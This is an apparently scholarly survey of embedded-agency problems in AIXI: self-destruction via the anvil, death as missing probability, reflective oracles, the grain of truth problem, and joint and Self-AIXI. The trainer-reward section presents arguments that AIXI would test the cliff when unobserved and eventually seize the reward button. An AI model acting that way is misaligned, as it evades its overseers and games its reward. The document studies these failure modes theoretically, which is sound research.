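The first two steps follow from the Cartesian boundary in AIXI's definition, and the third, taken literally, follows from them. The fourth needs further support, because an agent can avoid an event without understanding it. If AIXI predicted that its rewards would fall to zero once the anvil landed, it would leave the anvil alone, whatever it thought the reason was.

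The fourth step can also be read as a strong conclusion, that AIXI will destroy itself, or a weak one, that nothing in its definition guarantees that it won't. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.6 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left. It assigns probability p to receiving 1 in every cycle after the anvil falls, and otherwise expects 0 in every cycle. Its expected total reward is 600 if it leaves the anvil alone and 1,000p if it drops it, so it drops the anvil only if p is above 0.6. The strong conclusion requires a reason why p must eventually exceed 0.6, and Yudkowsky's comment doesn't give one. He adds that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent can always win back what it has lost. Some theorems about AIXI's performance need that assumption, but the formula doesn't, and AIXI's hypotheses include worlds where one mistake eliminates all later reward.

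The weak conclusion has better support, since an unlucky choice of universal machine can permanently worsen AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, which means that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. This includes dropping the anvil in the first cycle, so Pareto optimality does not guarantee that AIXI will avoid doing so.

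### Bensinger's dialogue

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) gives the fullest version of the argument, as a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes a scanner that passes over AIXItl's transistors and feeds their states to its input tape, so that AIXItl can learn how its circuits relate to its body and surroundings. Bensinger answers that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still be wrong about itself. Its formula assumes that it will always choose the best action, so knowing which cells store its memories would not lead it to expect damage to those cells to change its choices.

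AIXI would base its expectations about what follows the anvil's fall on what it had seen before. Bensinger suggests that an AIXI that had always been in a laboratory would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed that its camera lens sometimes gets gritty, it might expect a clearer view once the anvil had destroyed the camera.

Xia then suggests adding programs that halt, or a special symbol for death that only more of the same symbol can follow. Bensinger objects that such hypotheses would stay improbable. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then stops when the anvil lands needs extra instructions for stopping, so it starts with less weight than the program that carries on, and no evidence from before the anvil lands can change that. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut in bizarre ways while making toast, but who would not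 conclude that one more attempt would end the universe.

This reasoning assumes that a program needs an extra instruction to stop producing percepts, but it may not. A program could simulate the laboratory and print each signal that comes down the camera's cable. Once the simulated anvil cuts the cable, the program runs forever without printing anything more. Another program, perhaps equally short, might print zeros for a dead cable. Which kind has more weight depends on how the programs locate AIXI's percepts in the simulated world, and Bensinger doesn't calculate the weights.

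Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on Bensinger's drafts. One pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses necessarily include programs whose output ends, which can be interpreted as a belief in death. This researcher put the initial probability of dying at cycle t at about 2<sup>−K(t)</sup>, where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t. The researcher thought suitable experience could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, and said this deserved a formal proof or disproof.

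### The missing probability as a chance of death

A semimeasure's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After a history h and an action a<sub>t</sub>, the chance of death in an environment ν is

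$$L_\nu(h\,a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

An agent that receives no percept e<sub>t</sub> can never act again, because its policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends in a percept.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent values every policy exactly as it would if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 in every cycle. AIXI therefore behaves as if being dead were worth 0, although no designer chose that number. The proof uses the recursive definition of value. Under AIXI's original infinite-horizon formula, which ignores rewards in histories that end, the agent instead plans as if it could not die.

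With the recursive definition, the third step of the anvil argument is true only in a narrow sense. AIXI cannot represent the destruction of its chip, but it can represent the end of its percepts, which that destruction would cause.

If percepts are certain to continue, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. If percepts can stop, it can, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other values change. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, and that it seeks death whenever an action would bring it if all rewards are negative. For example, a robot that earns 0.6 per cycle should leave the anvil alone. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the robot earns −0.4 per cycle and does better by dropping the anvil on itself, which is worth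 0.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent has two actions, one of which may kill it. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the agent dies, meaning its percepts end, before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2<sup>−t</sup>. The table shows the value of always taking each action, first with these rewards and then with 3 subtracted from both.

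| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving each cycle | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reward per cycle | 1 | 2 |
| Value | 1 | 2/3 |
| Reward per cycle after subtracting 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Value after subtracting 3 | −2 | −1/3 |

Action 2 gives a reward one higher than action 1 in both cases. With positive rewards, the agent takes action 1, giving up the extra reward to stay alive. With negative rewards, it takes action 2, partly because that action might kill it.

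Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect as a tripwire. Once an agent with negative rewards was competent enough, it would have a reason to destroy itself instead of making itself more intelligent. Designers would not have to specify a forbidden act, which the agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

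The effect depends on interpreting the missing probability as the chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. It may only reflect hypotheses that have stopped making predictions. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and examine an agent that assumes it will receive the worst rewards the environment could still give.

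If 0 is the lowest possible reward, both readings give the same values. In the two-action example the lowest reward is 1, so the ignorant agent counts on at least 1 per cycle even after its predictions run out. Always taking action 2 is then worth

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\big(2\cdot2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\big)=\tfrac43,$$

which is more than the 1 it gets from action 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward gives −5/3 for action 2 and −2 for action 1, so the agent prefers action 2 either way. The reversal has disappeared, and a tripwire based on it would no longer work. If the missing probability really was a chance of death, however, this agent would be taking a deadly risk for one extra unit of reward.

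**Growing confidence in survival.** Suppose AIXI starts with equal weights on two environments that differ only in that one has a 10% chance of killing it in each cycle, while the other is safe. AIXI is actually in the dangerous one.

| Cycles survived | Weight of the dangerous environment | AIXI's estimate of dying in the next cycle | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
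| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

Every cycle AIXI survives counts as evidence of safety, and it can't learn from its own death, the only event that could count as evidence of danger. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that in any computable environment with a risk of death, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it tends to zero, however dangerous the environment is.

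The theorem covers only the actions AIXI takes. Suppose one action is always safe and another, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. An AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence about the cliff, so its suspicion that jumping is fatal does not change. In Martin and colleagues' example, AIXI becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

These results show that AIXI has a reason to avoid anything it expects to end its percepts, provided its rewards are not negative. But they don't show that it would expect an anvil to do this. Narrow escapes that leave no trace would also make it bolder.

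### Could AIXI learn to be careful?

Another of the anonymous researchers answered that any learner might drop the anvil before finding out that it is harmful, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. The anvil is then a trap, an irreversible mistake that a learner using trial and error can discover only by making it. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* said that children, too, would often maim or kill themselves if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed that understanding oneself as a physical thing may not be enough without plenty of experience. He added that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts out with no idea of death but eventually acquires one.

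Adults learn to avoid most fatal mistakes partly by seeing what happens to others. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't learn this way. He thinks of himself as one brain among many, so he can watch people suffer brain damage or take drugs and draw conclusions about himself. AIXI can predict those people just as well, but it has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of thing as they are.

Two readers constructed cases to get round this. One puts several AIXItls in a room with mirrors, cameras and access to each other's records of observations and rewards. The shortest program that accounts for all the records might produce them all in the same way, including that of the AIXItl doing the reasoning. If an anvil then crushed one machine and its record turned to garbage, the others could predict garbage and low rewards for themselves, which would give them a reason to stay away from anvils. The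 objection that the garbage is just another percept for the survivors, whose own percepts continue, is true but doesn't rule out this prediction. A more serious difficulty is that AIXItl is too large to be one of its own hypotheses, so it could only find a rough model that covered both itself and the other machines.

The other reader imagines a single AIXI running on linked machines in several cities. Whenever someone destroys one, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. If it earns less as a result, it has direct evidence that losing machines is bad, and losing the last one would continue the pattern. I think this is the best of the readers' cases because it needs no idea of a self. The argument works only for an agent that can lose part of its hardware and survive to learn from it.

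**Pain and minor damage.** Designers could give a single robot a similar warning by fitting sensors that lower the reward when something strikes its casing. AIXI could then learn to avoid blows long before it understood what the signal meant. Xia also proposes harmless experiments, such as holding a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. People rely on pain too, and those who can't feel it may blind themselves or lose limbs to untreated injuries, so needing a pain signal is not a weakness specific to AIXI. But the signal helps only with dangers that cause minor damage before fatal damage, and Bensinger notes that some dangers give no warning.

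**A trainer's rewards.** Hutter has suggested that a person could watch AIXI and raise or lower its rewards with a button. Xia would use the button to lower the reward a little each time AIXI approached a cliff. Bensinger has three replies:

- AIXI would learn what the trainer considers deadly. If it expects the trainer to overlook an unfamiliar danger, it has no reason to avoid that danger.
- Small, brief punishments don't teach it to fear a permanent loss. An AIXI that suspects a large reward at the bottom of the cliff may find the jump worth trying.
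- AIXI would notice that punishments come when a hand is near the button. It could then test what happens at the cliff when nobody is there, and would find that nothing does.

The earlier robot example shows how large the punishment must be. The robot earns 0.6 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to receiving 1 per cycle at the bottom of the cliff, a total gain of 400. It assigns the other 90% to the trainer withholding all reward for k cycles and then returning to 0.6. Jumping then has an expected gain of 40 and an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.6k, so the threat deters the robot only if k is at least 75. Bensinger concludes that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and that AIXI might then act mainly to avoid it. He also expects AIXI to seize the button once it has studied its trainer for long enough.

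Xia even suggests putting AIXI in a simulated hell before switching on its body, so that it would expect to return there if the body were destroyed. Bensinger doubts that such a false belief would affect only how AIXI thinks about death. If the fear is strong, it may distort other decisions, and if it is weak, AIXI will test it and find out that it is false.

The anonymous researcher who raised the point about traps thought that training might be easier than this suggests. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain by it, so nobody can prove that it will come close to the best possible behaviour in every environment. The researcher saw this as an advantage, because a trainer might be able to keep AIXI permanently satisfied with a cautious view of the world. Variants designed to explore more would be harder to control.

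### The comparison with human dualists

Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. People believed for centuries that they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine, so a dualistic agent could presumably do the same. In Wyeth's summary, Hutter expects AIXI to build a model of its body by watching itself act, as a person writing can see their hand holding the pen. The model might omit the part of the hardware that produces and stores AIXI's actions, but Hutter doesn't think this would matter in practice.

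An agent with a false theory of its own mind can still look after its body, as people have done. But pain, inherited fears and parents protected those people whatever they believed about souls, and AIXI has none of these protections unless a designer supplies them. People's beliefs about souls have also sometimes affected their behavior. Bensinger mentions people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind while complete destruction sets it free. An AIXI with similar expectations would avoid small injuries but not the anvil. It also couldn't correct its mistake as a person who believes in a soul can, because it has no alternative hypothesis to adopt.

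Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about whether experiments on AIXI's hardware could teach it that its thinking is physical, and eventually found that they had been using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The standard formula specifies what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not what it does after actions it would never have chosen, such as those an engineer causes by interfering with the chip.

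Suppose an engineer holds a magnet near the chip. AIXI's calculation gives "raise the left arm", but the chip sends "raise the right arm", and the camera shows the right arm going up.

| How AIXI treats its past actions | Action it reasons from | What it sees | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the action actually sent | raise right | right arm rises | its commands work as usual |
| Recalculates what it would have chosen | raise left | right arm rises | its commands go wrong near the magnet |

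In the first case, AIXI treats the mistake like a bad move that someone else made in a video game before handing over the controller, and learns nothing from it about the game's rules. Wyeth proposes the second definition, in which AIXI ignores the record of its actions and works out from its stored percepts what it would have done. After enough harmless tampering, it could learn that physical events near the chip interfere with its actions. It could then infer that crushing the chip would interfere with them permanently, perhaps leaving it with no further reward.

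Wyeth proves part of this. Suppose a rule f corrupts the redefined AIXI's actions in an environment μ. The agent then receives each series of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI would in an environment that combined μ and f. If f is computable, that combined environment is already among AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI handles the corruption as well as it handles any other feature of the world. The same idea is in one of the anonymous comments, where AIXI believes that it moved one arm and sees the other one move.

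The theorem doesn't cover destruction of the chip. AIXI would learn to avoid that only if engineers first tampered with the chip without destroying it, and AIXI generalised correctly from mild interference to complete destruction. The theorem also assumes that the chip calculates the best action exactly whenever nobody is interfering. A real machine would only approximate that action, and with more computing power it might mistake its own earlier, poorer choices for corrupted ones. Wyeth has not managed to prove what it would then do. He accepts that the version that trusts its record of actions may eventually destroy itself.

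### Destruction and damage

The strong conclusion fails for destruction. AIXI can assign a probability to the end of its percepts or to a permanent loss of reward, and with suitable experience and non-negative rewards it could avoid both. Nobody has shown that every AIXI must at some point expect to gain from the anvil. The weak conclusion still holds, because whether AIXI avoids the anvil depends on its prior, its training, the scale of its rewards and a detail of its definition. One of the anonymous researchers thought that such arguments matter only for an AIXI far beyond human intelligence, but a much less intelligent robot could also destroy itself, for example by falling off a cliff.

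Damage that leaves the agent running is a harder case, because the percepts don't end and there may be no missing probability to indicate the damage. Suppose a screen shows in each cycle which of ten buttons gives a reward of 1, for 100 cycles. Before the first cycle, AIXI can take a drug that gives a reward of 1 at once but makes it press buttons at random from then on. The drug leaves the screen and the buttons as they were. AIXI's formula calculates value as if the agent will keep pressing the right button, so the result is 101 for taking the drug and 100 for refusing. AIXI takes the drug and ends up with a total reward of about 11.

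Small doses of the drug beforehand would not help an AIXI that trusts its record of actions. It would see that wrong buttons gave no reward and right ones gave a reward of 1, as the screen had indicated. Wyeth's version would notice that the presses it had calculated were not having their usual effect, and could learn to refuse the drug. An approximation of AIXI that assumes its later choices will be the best possible makes the opposite mistake about upgrades, seeing no benefit in a faster chip that would improve those choices unless someone rewards it directly for installing one.

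Wyeth's repair relies on accurate memories, since AIXI needs its stored percepts to work out what it would have done. If damage changes those percepts, AIXI will calculate the wrong actions and may draw the wrong lesson. Bensinger similarly argues that training AIXI by punishing it for tampering with its memory achieves little if the tampering makes it forget the punishment. Xia answers that a trainer could punish AIXI for getting close to such tampering, but this again requires the trainer to foresee the danger.

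In work on the memory of intelligent agents, Orseau and Ring drop the assumption that an agent keeps a perfect record of its past. A real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. They show that in some such environments, only an agent that behaves randomly can be optimal. For example, suppose an agent must turn left at one junction and right at the next, the junctions look identical, and something erases its memory in between. Any fixed rule makes it turn the same way both times, so it always fails. If it tosses a coin at each junction, it succeeds a quarter of the time. AIXI's formula gives it no reason to toss a coin, because the formula is based on the assumption that AIXI will remember the first turn.

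## Self-reference: agents that cannot fit inside their own hypotheses

AIXI misjudges drugs and faster chips because its formula contains no hypothesis about AIXI itself. Most guarantees for agents that learn by Bayes' rule assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, with positive prior weight, which learning theorists call realizability. In game theory, where a player must learn the other players' strategies, a prior that gives positive weight to their actual strategies is said to contain a "grain of truth".

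The assumption is hard to meet for an agent that is part of its world, because its true environment depends on the agent's own computation and may contain other agents trying to predict it.

### What realizability guarantees

If the true environment has weight w, the agent's total surprise is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) bits greater than that of a predictor who knew the true environment, as in Solomonoff induction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* relies on a stronger guarantee, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. With probability 1, the mixture's forecasts of the entire remaining future converge to the correct ones. This holds even if the world keeps changing, for example because other agents in it are learning, as long as some hypothesis describes how it changes.

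In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this result to games that the same players repeat forever. If every player knows the game, plays a best response to their beliefs, and has a prior with a grain of truth, their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

The bound on surprise does not require realizability, because it holds for every hypothesis in the mixture, true or not. The mixture therefore predicts about as well as its best hypothesis, which may still predict poorly.

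Suppose a coin is fair, but a predictor considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time, and starts with equal weight on each. Every head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 3, and every tail divides them by 3. After three more heads than tails, the odds are 27 to 1 and the predictor gives heads a probability of 73%. In a long series of fair tosses, one side is usually well ahead, so the predictor is usually almost certain of one false hypothesis, and it occasionally switches to the other.

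Its total surprise stays within one bit of the better hypothesis, as guaranteed. But it is badly calibrated, because when it assigns heads a probability of 75%, heads comes up only half the time. It also bets badly. If it is offered a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if the leading side comes up, it buys whenever that side is at least three ahead, and loses 0.20 on average each time. It never learns to stop, however many tosses it sees, because it has no hypothesis in which the coin is fair.

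### Why AIXI and AIXItl are missing from their own lists

AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approach from below. Solomonoff's mixture of these hypotheses is also lower semicomputable, so the predictor is itself one of the hypotheses. Choosing actions takes AIXI outside this class, because it must determine which of two values is higher. Rising lower bounds on both values never settle that, since the lower one may still overtake the other. AIXI is therefore less computable than every environment it considers. An environment whose percepts depend on another AIXI's actions is generally not among its hypotheses, and the convergence theorem does not apply there.

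AIXItl is computable, but it has the same problem with running time. It considers only worlds that a program of at most l bits can run in at most t steps per cycle, and its own calculation takes about 2<sup>l</sup> × t steps, or about a billion when l = 20 and t = 1,000. A program that simulated a world containing AIXItl, step by step, would need at least that many steps in each cycle, but AIXItl allows only a thousand. It therefore gives such a program zero probability, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Raising t to a billion doesn't help, because AIXItl's own running time rises to about 10<sup>15</sup> steps.

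A faster program may happen to produce the same percepts, as the program "every action gives a reward of 0" did for the AIXItl that overheated the box. But such a program may not exist.

Some very small lists do contain the best responses to themselves. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. A player who expects such an opponent should cooperate until a defection seems close and then defect, which is itself a strategy on the list.

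This fails if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks the opponent may be playing tit for tat can have a reason to cooperate again after a defection, which none of the original strategies does.

Adding the missing best response to the list may not solve the problem, because the opponent must then consider one more strategy, and its own best response may change to something not on the first player's list. Adding that strategy changes the first player's best response again. The grain of truth problem is to find a large list that already contains every best response this process would add. Several impossibility results from 1997 to 2005 show that no such list can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

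Simulation is circular in the same way, since two players who predict each other by running copies of each other never finish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks about Westley.

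### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. It can't do this for programs that consult the oracle itself, so theorists usually add a stronger oracle for those programs, then an even stronger one for programs that use the second, and so on without end. An agent that uses one of these oracles can reason about weaker agents but not about agents that use the same oracle.

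In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano describe an oracle that can answer questions about programs with access to that same oracle. They wanted a version of game theory that treats other players as part of the environment, no more special than "rocks or clouds".

A question to the oracle O has three parts: a program T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and may consult O. Writing λ<sub>T</sub> for the program's output probabilities when it uses O, the oracle is reflective if

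$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers yes},\qquad \lambda_T(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers no}.$$

If the probability is exactly p, neither rule applies and the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom resolves the liar paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Always saying yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always saying no would be wrong, because it would always output 1. If the oracle says yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither rule applies and the answer is allowed. Any other frequency would break one of the rules.

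The oracle also has some freedom with programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5, but it can switch from yes to no anywhere in between, such as at 0.4. Someone who finds that switching point by trying different values of p will conclude that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. In effect, the oracle has divided the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs, turning a semimeasure into a probability measure.

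### Matching pennies through a reflective oracle

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. A player who predicts the other's choice can always win, so if each simulates the other, the simulations never settle on a pair of choices. Matching pennies is the simplest game in which this happens.

Leike and colleagues give a general recipe for choosing between two actions with the oracle. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

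$$\frac{V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1}{2},$$

where V is the expected reward of each action. It asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes.

Let q be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1's expected payoff is q for heads and 1 − q for tails, so the formula equals q. Player 1 therefore asks whether player 2 shows heads with probability above 1/2. By the same calculation, player 2 asks whether player 1 shows tails with probability above 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes.

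| Suppose player 2 shows heads | Answer to player 1 | Player 1 shows | Answer to player 2 | Player 2 shows | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than half the time | yes | heads | no | tails | no |
| less than half the time | no | tails | yes | heads | no |
| exactly half the time | yes half the time | each side half the time | yes half the time | each side half the time | yes |

The oracle must answer both questions at random with equal odds. Each player then shows heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium of the game. Both players follow a fixed rule without deciding to randomise, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

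Every program here halts. Player 1 asks the oracle about a program that runs player 2's program, which calls the oracle once and stops. The circularity remains, but it now lies in the requirement that the oracle's answers be consistent with one another. A fixed-point theorem shows that consistent answers exist.

### Reflective AIXI and the grain of truth

Reflective AIXI is AIXI with a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses are all the programs that can consult the oracle, with their missing probabilities shared out as above. The mixture of all these hypotheses is itself a program that can consult the oracle. It updates its weights using its own predictions, but only those for shorter histories, so the definition isn't circular.

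The agent can use the oracle to approximate the value of every action to any precision, and then choose by the method from matching pennies. If the two values are 0.7 and 0.4, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.65, and the oracle must answer yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

Every step uses only ordinary computation and the oracle, so reflective AIXI is a program of the kind it has hypotheses about. When a computable world contains several reflective AIXIs, each of them has that world among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues prove this for every prior whose weights a program can approach from below. The resulting class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all such priors over the class. This solves the grain of truth problem for a very large class.

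The original existence proof gave no way to construct a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a search that converges to one. It lists all possible questions and builds tables of answers. A table at level k gives the probability of a yes for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2<sup>−k</sup>. The search runs every program in those questions for k steps to check whether the table already breaks one of the oracle's rules. If the table passes, the search extends it to another question with finer rounding. If no extension passes, the search goes back and tries a different table.

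Each level has finitely many tables, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one path continues through every level. The search therefore returns to any given level only finitely often, and its answers converge. Nothing in the search shows when they have converged, so the oracle is limit computable but not computable.

The oracle can answer questions about what programs output, but it is too weak to decide whether programs halt. If it could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself in advance and do the opposite every time, and the oracle would no longer have the option of answering at random.

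In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They point out that a limit-computable oracle gives it an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. Exact AIXI has no such result. Reflective AIXI also avoids the problem of ties between actions because its oracle can randomise.

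If the players know each other's strategies, Leike and colleagues show that every computable game has a set of mutually best strategies, and that these strategies are limit computable. The problem is harder when players have to learn each other's strategies, as in Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where Bayesian players know only the game. Wyeth and colleagues write that Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to this problem fully correctly. They prove that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over the new class approach an ε-Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. These players end up randomising where the equilibrium requires it, although Bayesian reasoning does not itself require this.

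If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues again use matching pennies to show this. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always showing heads. Player 2 wins one third but could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. Yet both can be Bayesian agents with the true environment on their lists of hypotheses. Each has a prior under which departing from its routine would very probably end all future reward, so it keeps to the routine and never sees the evidence that would correct this belief.

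The convergence theorem still holds here because both agents correctly predict what happens while they follow their routines. They are wrong only about what would happen if they did something else. A grain of truth guarantees correct predictions along the path the agent takes, but acting well also depends on what would happen along other paths.

Thompson sampling removes this obstacle. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, rather than averaging over all of them. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. Eventually it tries the departures it had avoided. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in a computable game use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is within ε of a best response tends to 1, even if none of them knew the game at the start.

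The theorem offers weaker protection than it seems to, because an agent that keeps experimenting in a world with traps may do itself permanent damage. Once nothing it does makes any difference, every action is a best response. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes this point about exploring agents in general and treats safe exploration as an open problem.

### What the oracle costs

The search for a reflective oracle takes unlimited time, and nobody can tell how far along it is. Wyeth and Hutter call the reliance on unbounded computation a serious limitation and say it isn't clear how reflective AIXI would treat its own improvement.

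There are also many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers. Suppose two players both win if their coins match. Each asks the oracle whether the other shows heads with a probability above 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, since both players show heads. An oracle that always answers no is also consistent, as is one that tosses a fair coin to answer each question. The definition doesn't favour any of them. In a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach.

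This is why all the agents must use the same oracle. If player 1's oracle returns yes and player 2's returns no, player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, and both lose every round while expecting to win. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the shared oracle a source of "precomputed consistency". The agents agree about each other because their agreement was computed outside the game beforehand, and real agents would have to reach it by other means.

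How the oracle divides missing probability is equally arbitrary. Solomonoff's prior favours simple hypotheses, but when a program may never finish, the oracle can assign the leftover probability to 1 or to 0 regardless of simplicity, and this choice changes the mixture's predictions.

Reflective AIXI also keeps the Cartesian boundary. Its world can now contain agents as powerful as itself, including copies of itself, but each hypothesis still takes in the agent's actions and returns percepts. Like AIXI, it assumes that its later choices will be the best available, so it would make the same mistake about the drug.

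### Joint AIXI: treating one's own actions as data

A more direct way to put the agent into its hypotheses is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter examined the simplest version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's distribution to the interleaved series of actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, it predicts which percepts would follow in that series, and then plans as AIXI does.

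AIXI updates the weight of a hypothesis according to how well it predicted the percepts, given the actions, while Joint AIXI also counts how well it predicted the actions. Suppose each percept copies the agent's last action, and the agent has chosen 1 in each of the first ten cycles. Here are two invented hypotheses that start with equal weight.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the ten actions | Probability of the ten percepts, given the actions | AIXI's weight | Joint AIXI's weight |
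|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts at random, and percepts always copy actions | 0.001 | 1 | 74% | 0.3% |
| The agent always chooses 1, and percepts copy actions 90% of the time | 1 | 0.35 | 26% | 99.7% |

The first hypothesis is right about the environment, but joint AIXI nearly discards it for being wrong about the agent. The full Solomonoff distribution would soon recover, because it includes a third hypothesis in which the agent always chooses 1 and percepts always copy actions. More generally, if a program can generate the actions, some hypothesis gets both the actions and the percepts right. The problem could last only if no program can generate the actions.

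Wyeth and Hutter prove that, in the copying world, there is an infinite series of actions for which the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to all the true percepts so far tends to zero. Its total surprise therefore grows without limit, even though the copying world is easy to predict. AIXI's own mixture can't fail this way because the copying world has a fixed weight among its hypotheses, and the probability the mixture gives to the true percepts never falls below that weight.

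Dividing the distribution's probabilities for the next symbol by their sum, which can be less than 1, repairs the fault for deterministic environments. In any such environment, the resulting agent learns to give the true next percept a probability that approaches 1, whatever actions an adversary chooses.

Together, the two theorems imply that the original joint distribution fails in the copying world because it keeps giving too much probability to there being no next percept, rather than to the wrong percept. Dividing by the sum changes only the missing probability, and that is enough to make the predictions correct. Under Martin and colleagues' interpretation, an agent using the original distribution would keep expecting to die when nothing threatens it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to worlds that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

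In both theorems, an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose a series that defeats its predictions. This can't be ruled out because joint AIXI is incomputable, so its actions need not come from any program on its list. Neither the failure theorem nor the repair therefore proves whether joint AIXI behaves well or badly. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the technical difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions separately.

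### Self-AIXI: planning with a forecast of one's own choices

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment, as AIXI does, and another about which policy it is itself following. In each cycle, it estimates the value of each possible action, assuming that it will afterwards act as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. It therefore optimises only its next action and doesn't plan all its later ones, as AIXI does.

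Suppose one door gives a reward of 0.5, and another leads to a room where pulling a lever gives 1. AIXI takes the second door because it assumes it will pull the lever. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 30% probability to pulling the lever, it values the second door at 0.3 and takes the first. Once in the room, it would pull the lever, since that is the best next step. After seeing itself do so a few times, it raises its forecast above 50% and starts to choose the second door. But if it never enters the room and nothing similar happens elsewhere, its low forecast can persist.

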